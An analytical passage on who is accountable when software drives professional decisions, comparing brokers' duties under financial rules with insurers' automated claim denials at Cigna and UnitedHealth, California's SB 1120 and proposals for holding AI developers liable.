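Firms were worst at explaining to clients what had gone wrong. Clients usually found out because an outsider asked or a regulator published it. Firms were better at compensating them, mostly where a regulator had stated the amount of the loss, as at AXA Rosenberg, Betterment and Two Sigma. Where the SEC published no total, as with Wealthfront and Ally Invest, clients received no compensation under its orders.

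### The features that did the work

Eight features of the financial rules account for most of this pattern. A duty triggered by making a recommendation binds whoever speaks to the client, even if software made the choice. When nothing triggers that duty, as when the nurse uses an outside agent at Robinhood, no company has to check whether her trades make sense for her.

The duty also has to fall on both the person and the firm. If only the firm is accountable, the people who made the decision may lose nothing, as happened at Schwab. The aviation rule that Elish describes holds only the person accountable, which gives the company less reason to build a system that a person can control.

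A *duty to understand* stops people from using ignorance as a defence. Without it, some of Western's brokers would have had a good defence, since they sincerely thought GWG still invested in life insurance. Brokers also have a *duty to know the client*, which Robinhood neglected when it left most options approvals to bots.

*Supervision with records* lets someone reconstruct a decision later. Because of gaps in its records, Betterment could not tell the SEC which clients had switched on its tax service at certain times. *Control of conflicts* matters because a firm's incentives can shape what its software does without any salesperson acting on them, as happened with the cash in Schwab's portfolios.

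*Limits on waiver* stop a firm from using its contract to escape its other duties. BlueCrest's prospectus denied any obligation to treat investors fairly, and that statement had no effect only because British rules overrode it. Finally, *licences that can be lost* give regulators power over people who can afford a fine. Barr Rosenberg could pay $2.5 million, but he was still barred from the industry. SABIS, a technology supplier without a financial licence, was not fined in the TSB case.

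These features depend on each other. Without records, a regulator can hardly enforce a duty to understand, and records are of little use to a client who has validly waived that duty.

### Doctors who sign an insurer's denials

American health insurers employ doctors, called medical directors, to decide whether a treatment was medically necessary, and so whether the plan must pay for it. Like brokers, these doctors put their names to decisions that software may have made.

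In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna keeps a list of the tests and procedures it accepts for particular illnesses. A computer flags claims that don't match the list, and a doctor signs the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ..."

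Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, which is nearly 80 doctors' full-time work for the two months. One doctor denied 121,000 claims. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many claims they had cleared.

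PxDx is much simpler than a modern AI model. It is essentially a list, and any doctor could have read it and understood why it flagged a claim. The doctors still didn't check, because the process didn't give them the file or the time, so a more explainable system would not have helped these patients.

One of them was Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland whose physician had ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". He appealed, and another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test, and the company paid.

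Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Members of its Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans for people on the federal programme for older Americans, appealed about one in five refusals to approve a procedure in advance. About 80% of those appeals succeeded, according to figures that a congressional committee cited and ProPublica reported.

Cigna's savings depended on denying claims without properly reviewing them. Processing a medical denial in the usual way can cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had paid many small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list of procedures it denied without a proper review. It estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. If a proper review cost $200, reviewing those claims would cost $3.56 million, which is more than the denials would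 save. If Cigna had had a real duty to check each claim, it would probably have kept paying for the test.

Some of the care would then have been unnecessary, and everyone who pays premiums would have shared its cost. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the list, said the list was meant to catch unneeded or even harmful care, and that reviewing each denial by hand would raise administrative costs.

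Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the reviews take place after treatment, so nobody is denied care. It also said it was "incorrect" that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them, but would not explain further. According to Hilton in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, Cigna later said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx.

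### Where the lawsuits stand

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case proceed. At that stage he had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, including that Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors used an algorithm called PxDx. Drozd disagreed, holding that the plan's plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also doubted that a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could oversee the algorithm.

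The rest of the ruling was less helpful to the patients. Three of the six plaintiffs lost their claims about PxDx because Cigna's unrebutted evidence showed that PxDx had not processed their insurance claims. All six lost their claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Randall Rentsch was also too late to sue under California law because an earlier denial letter had told him about PxDx. Drozd let the plaintiffs try to correct these problems. In its formal reply, Cigna (2025) denied that it had broken federal benefits law and that PxDx is an "algorithm".

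Another plaintiff left on 12 August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), so only Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh remain. Going by the 2025 ruling, only Dababneh can still rely on California's rule that a licensed professional must make medical denials. Drozd confirmed that the patients could seek an order to change how Cigna handles claims. He did not decide whether they could make Cigna give up its gains, so they might win and recover little money.

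By late August Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a class of patients, according to their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). They are sharing witnesses with a similar class action in Connecticut, which Cigna called a baseless "copycat suit", Healthcare Dive reported.

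The case against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a tool closer to modern AI. It compares a patient with about six million others to predict how many days of care he should need after leaving hospital, according to Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026). Potter is a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the health insurance industry. He writes that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation for Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old with a broken leg and ankle, and that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died.

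The complaint's 90% figure for nH Predict, which people often quote as its error rate, is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. Only about 0.2% of patients appealed, which would be two appeals out of 1,000 denials. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the figure is a poor guide to the other 998. The low appeal rate is more worrying, because it means that almost nobody outside the company tested its decisions.

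UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to decide coverage. Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but let the plaintiffs sue for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In both cases the patients rely heavily on an insurer's own promise that a human would decide, so an insurer that dropped the promise would be harder to sue.

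In March 2026 a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to disclose documents about its use of the nH Predict software (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026), including records of how the software works, who developed it, whether it was meant to replace doctors' judgement, how the company evaluated and paid the staff who make care recommendations, and what the company's AI Review Board did. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the source code, data or rules. The order is a useful model for other AI cases, because a company's goals and incentives are better evidence than its code of whether software replaced a professional.

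The patients may still struggle to get compensation. One of their theories is that everyone in the class overpaid for insurance because UnitedHealth did not provide the review it had promised (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave*, 2026). UnitedHealth wants to use the filed-rate doctrine as a defence, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator. On 1 September the magistrate judge let UnitedHealth amend its answer (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). If the defence succeeds, the patients may have to prove losses from individual denials, which is harder to do for a whole class.

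UnitedHealth Group denied the allegations three days later in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). In May the court expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, according to Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). That date is four years after Lokken's family sued, and the September extension may push it back.

### What SB 1120 adds

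California responded with SB 1120, in force since January 2025. Under the law, only a licensed physician or other health professional may decide whether care is medically necessary, and insurers' contractors must comply too, according to DLA Piper's *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024).

Most of that requirement was already in state law. According to the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), only a licensed professional "competent to evaluate" the clinical issues could issue a medical denial, and wilful violations by health plans were a crime. The important addition is that the professional must consider the patient's medical history and circumstances, along with the treating doctor's recommendation. The software may not base its output solely on data about groups of patients, and state inspectors can examine the software.

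The law appears to cover reviews after treatment as well as before it, according to Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*. If so, Cigna's point about the timing of its reviews would not exempt PxDx.

Insurers may still let software approve claims on its own. They need a professional only for decisions that go against a patient, so doctors can spend their time on the cases where a mistake would hurt the patient. Finance has no equally simple division, because a client can lose money by buying a fund or by not buying it.

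The California Medical Association sponsored the bill, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. Doctors stand to gain from a law that makes it harder for insurers to refuse payment, though that doesn't make the law wrong.

SB 1120 sets no minimum time for a review and gives patients no new right to sue. It also does not cover many patients, because federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage plans such as Lokken's and plans in which an employer pays its workers' medical bills itself. Federal rules do require Medicare Advantage insurers to consider each patient's circumstances.

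### The eight features in the insurance cases

Health insurance has counterparts to most of these features of the financial rules, but several had little or no effect in practice when Cigna's doctors were signing denials in batches.

| Feature | Cigna's system, as reported | Under SB 1120 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty triggered by the decision | Present | Present |
| Duties on both person and firm | Absent for the doctor | Little changed |
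| Duty to understand | On paper | Clearer |
| Duty to know the patient | On paper | Present |
| Supervision with records | On paper | Stronger |
| Control of conflicts | On paper | Unchanged |
| Limits on waiver | Present | Present |
| Licences that can be lost | On paper | Unchanged |

A denial is easier to recognise than a recommendation, so the trigger should work better than it does in finance. But insurers can relabel denials, much as Robinhood says its AI assistant's answers are not recommendations. One of the California plaintiffs lost her claim for benefits because of a "missing or invalid" billing code. If an insurer treats a mismatch as a coding problem rather than a medical judgement, the rule about doctors may not apply.

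Both lawsuits are against companies, and the law that restricts who may deny a claim does not make clear what the doctor who denies it personally owes the patient. A broker personally owes his client a duty, but American courts have often been reluctant to find that an insurer's doctor, who does not treat the patient and may never speak to her, owes her a duty of care.

California's old competence requirement concerned the doctor's training, and every doctor who signed PxDx denials may have met it. The brokers' duty to understand is stronger because it applies to each recommendation. SB 1120 moves health insurance closer to that standard by requiring the doctor to consider the individual patient.

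Cigna kept records, but its scorecards measured speed. The average time per denial later became the patients' best evidence that nobody had reviewed their claims. A regulator could ask any insurer for that figure without understanding the insurer's software.

Conflicts of interest are the biggest gap. An insurer that pays claims from its own funds keeps whatever it doesn't pay out. Potter writes that naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built nH Predict, set a target for 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to individual patients, staff had almost no room to disagree with the prediction. California bans contracts that pay doctors to withhold specific necessary care, but a speed scorecard or a length-of-stay target may not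 count as such a payment. SB 1120 does not address these scorecards or targets.

Federal law voids terms that relieve a benefit plan's fiduciary of responsibility, so Cigna could not have patients waive its duties. A plan can still shorten the time allowed for suing. Rentsch's plan gave him three years to sue for his benefits, and he missed the deadline.

Many states required a doctor's review before an insurer could deny a claim on medical grounds, so Cigna needed licensed doctors for its PxDx system even though it did not need their judgement. If a licensing rule does not include a duty to examine the case, a company can pay licence holders just to sign. Medical boards may have the power to stop this. In *Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1997), an Arizona appeals court held that the state's board could discipline an insurer's medical director over a refusal to approve surgery. No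 board seems to have disciplined a doctor over PxDx.

### Difficulties in copying the rules

When a firm and its employees share a duty, the weakest employee may end up bearing it. ProPublica named three of Cigna's doctors and published how many claims each had denied, while the people who set up the scorecards stayed anonymous. An employee who refuses to sign may lose her job, and the company can replace her within a week.

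But the doctors were not moral crumple zones in Elish's sense, because anyone who signs 121,000 denials in two months knows she is not reviewing them. Excusing her completely would remove the one person in the process who could refuse. A fairer rule would make the firm prove it gave her enough time and information, and reduce her penalty if it could not. Regulators could check this from the firm's logs. Employees would also need protection from dismissal for rejecting the software's output.

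The rules also depend on a regulator with enough staff to enforce them. Cigna had used its system for more than a decade before ProPublica reported on it, and Maryland's insurance regulator commented on it from a reporter's description. In 2023 alone, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval. Patients appealed about 12% of those denials and won more than 80% of the appeals, Potter writes. About 2.8 million denials went unchallenged.

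A regulator could check for wrongful denials without reading all 2.8 million files. It could compare how long insurers spend on each denial, then examine a random sample from the fastest insurers. Suppose it checks 400 unappealed denials at one insurer and finds that 80 were wrong. The true rate is then probably between 16% and 24%, which is precise enough to justify action. The regulator could then order the insurer to review the rest at its own expense. Private lawsuits add some pressure, but they are slow, as the Cigna and UnitedHealth cases show.

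Licensing is harder to copy where no profession exists. In many places, a letting agent who turns down a tenant because of a screening score does not need a licence, and neither does a recruiter who rejects an applicant because of a ranking. If 50,000 recruiters each had to pay $500 and study for 40 hours, with their time valued at $30 an hour, the initial cost would be $85 million. Licensing would also keep some capable people out of the job.

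Most of the other features can work in jobs that aren't professions, such as recruiting. A legislature could give recruiters and their firms a duty to consider each applicant, require them to keep records, and forbid them to contract out of these duties. Instead of licensing recruiters, it could require firms to certify their own staff every year, as British financial firms do, and let a regulator ban people after serious misconduct. The threat of a ban would be weaker than the threat of losing a medical licence that took a decade to earn, but this system would cost far less than licensing.

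### Reaching the developer

None of this applies to a company that only supplies the model, and investment law has the same gap. UnitedHealth owns naviHealth, so patients could sue both. SB 1120 covers contractors that review claims for an insurer, but probably not the developer of a general-purpose model those contractors use.

There is an economic case for making developers pay for the harm their models cause. Suppose a fault in a model costs clients $5,000 a year at each of 1,000 firms, or $5 million in total, and the developer could fix it for $200,000. No firm would spend $200,000 to prevent a loss of $5,000 a year, even if it had access to the model. The developer would spend it if it had to cover the losses at all 1,000 firms.

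Many laws make liability depend on intent, which software lacks, so companies might escape those laws by having software do an employee's work. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose a general approach to this problem. They compare AI programs to agents that act for people and create risks for others. They would hold these agents to objective standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability, or presume that they intend the foreseeable results of their actions. The people and companies that design, deploy and use a program would carry the liability, because the program itself cannot be held liable.

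Under one proposal, defamation law would treat a false statement by an AI program as the result of a defective product, regardless of whether anyone acted with malice. Copyright law would protect a developer that had taken a set of reasonable steps to reduce infringement, even if some infringement still occurred.

An objective standard would change little for the SEC, which can already punish an adviser's negligence under section 206(2). It would matter more to clients, because private claims for securities fraud generally require proof of intent or recklessness. But the standard does not determine which company has to meet it. If a broker relays a portfolio from a vendor's tool that runs on another company's model, all three could argue that they took reasonable care. Comparing the AI to an agent could even hurt the nurse at Robinhood, because the law usually holds a principal responsible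 for her agent, and she gave the AI its instructions.

Since January 2026, a narrower law in California, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. This removes one source of Matthias's responsibility gap, but the client still has to prove that the company owed her a duty and caused her loss.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A court may presume a defect if technical complexity makes it too hard for the victim to prove one. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so a patient who broke a bone because faulty software delayed her treatment might be able to claim. It does not cover purely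 financial losses, such as an investor's loss of $46,000 on an unsuitable fund.

US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let people sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. Its definition of harm includes financial injury, so it would go further for investors than the European directive does. Investors would still find it difficult to prove a defect when a forecast simply turns out badly.

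Full liability for every bad output could also lead developers to block questions about money and health, which would hurt people who cannot afford an adviser. The developer of a general-purpose system also cannot know a client's savings, debts and plans as her broker can.

A more limited option would require developers to publish something like a prospectus. Before selling a model for use in advice or claims decisions, a developer would have to disclose the model's test results for specific groups, its known weaknesses and any payments that affect its rankings, and announce later changes. Like a company that issues bonds, the developer would be liable for false statements and serious omissions. The broker or doctor would remain responsible for applying the information to the individual client or patient. Western's brokers had a document like that and did not read it, so the developer's duty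 to publish would need to supplement the broker's duty to understand.
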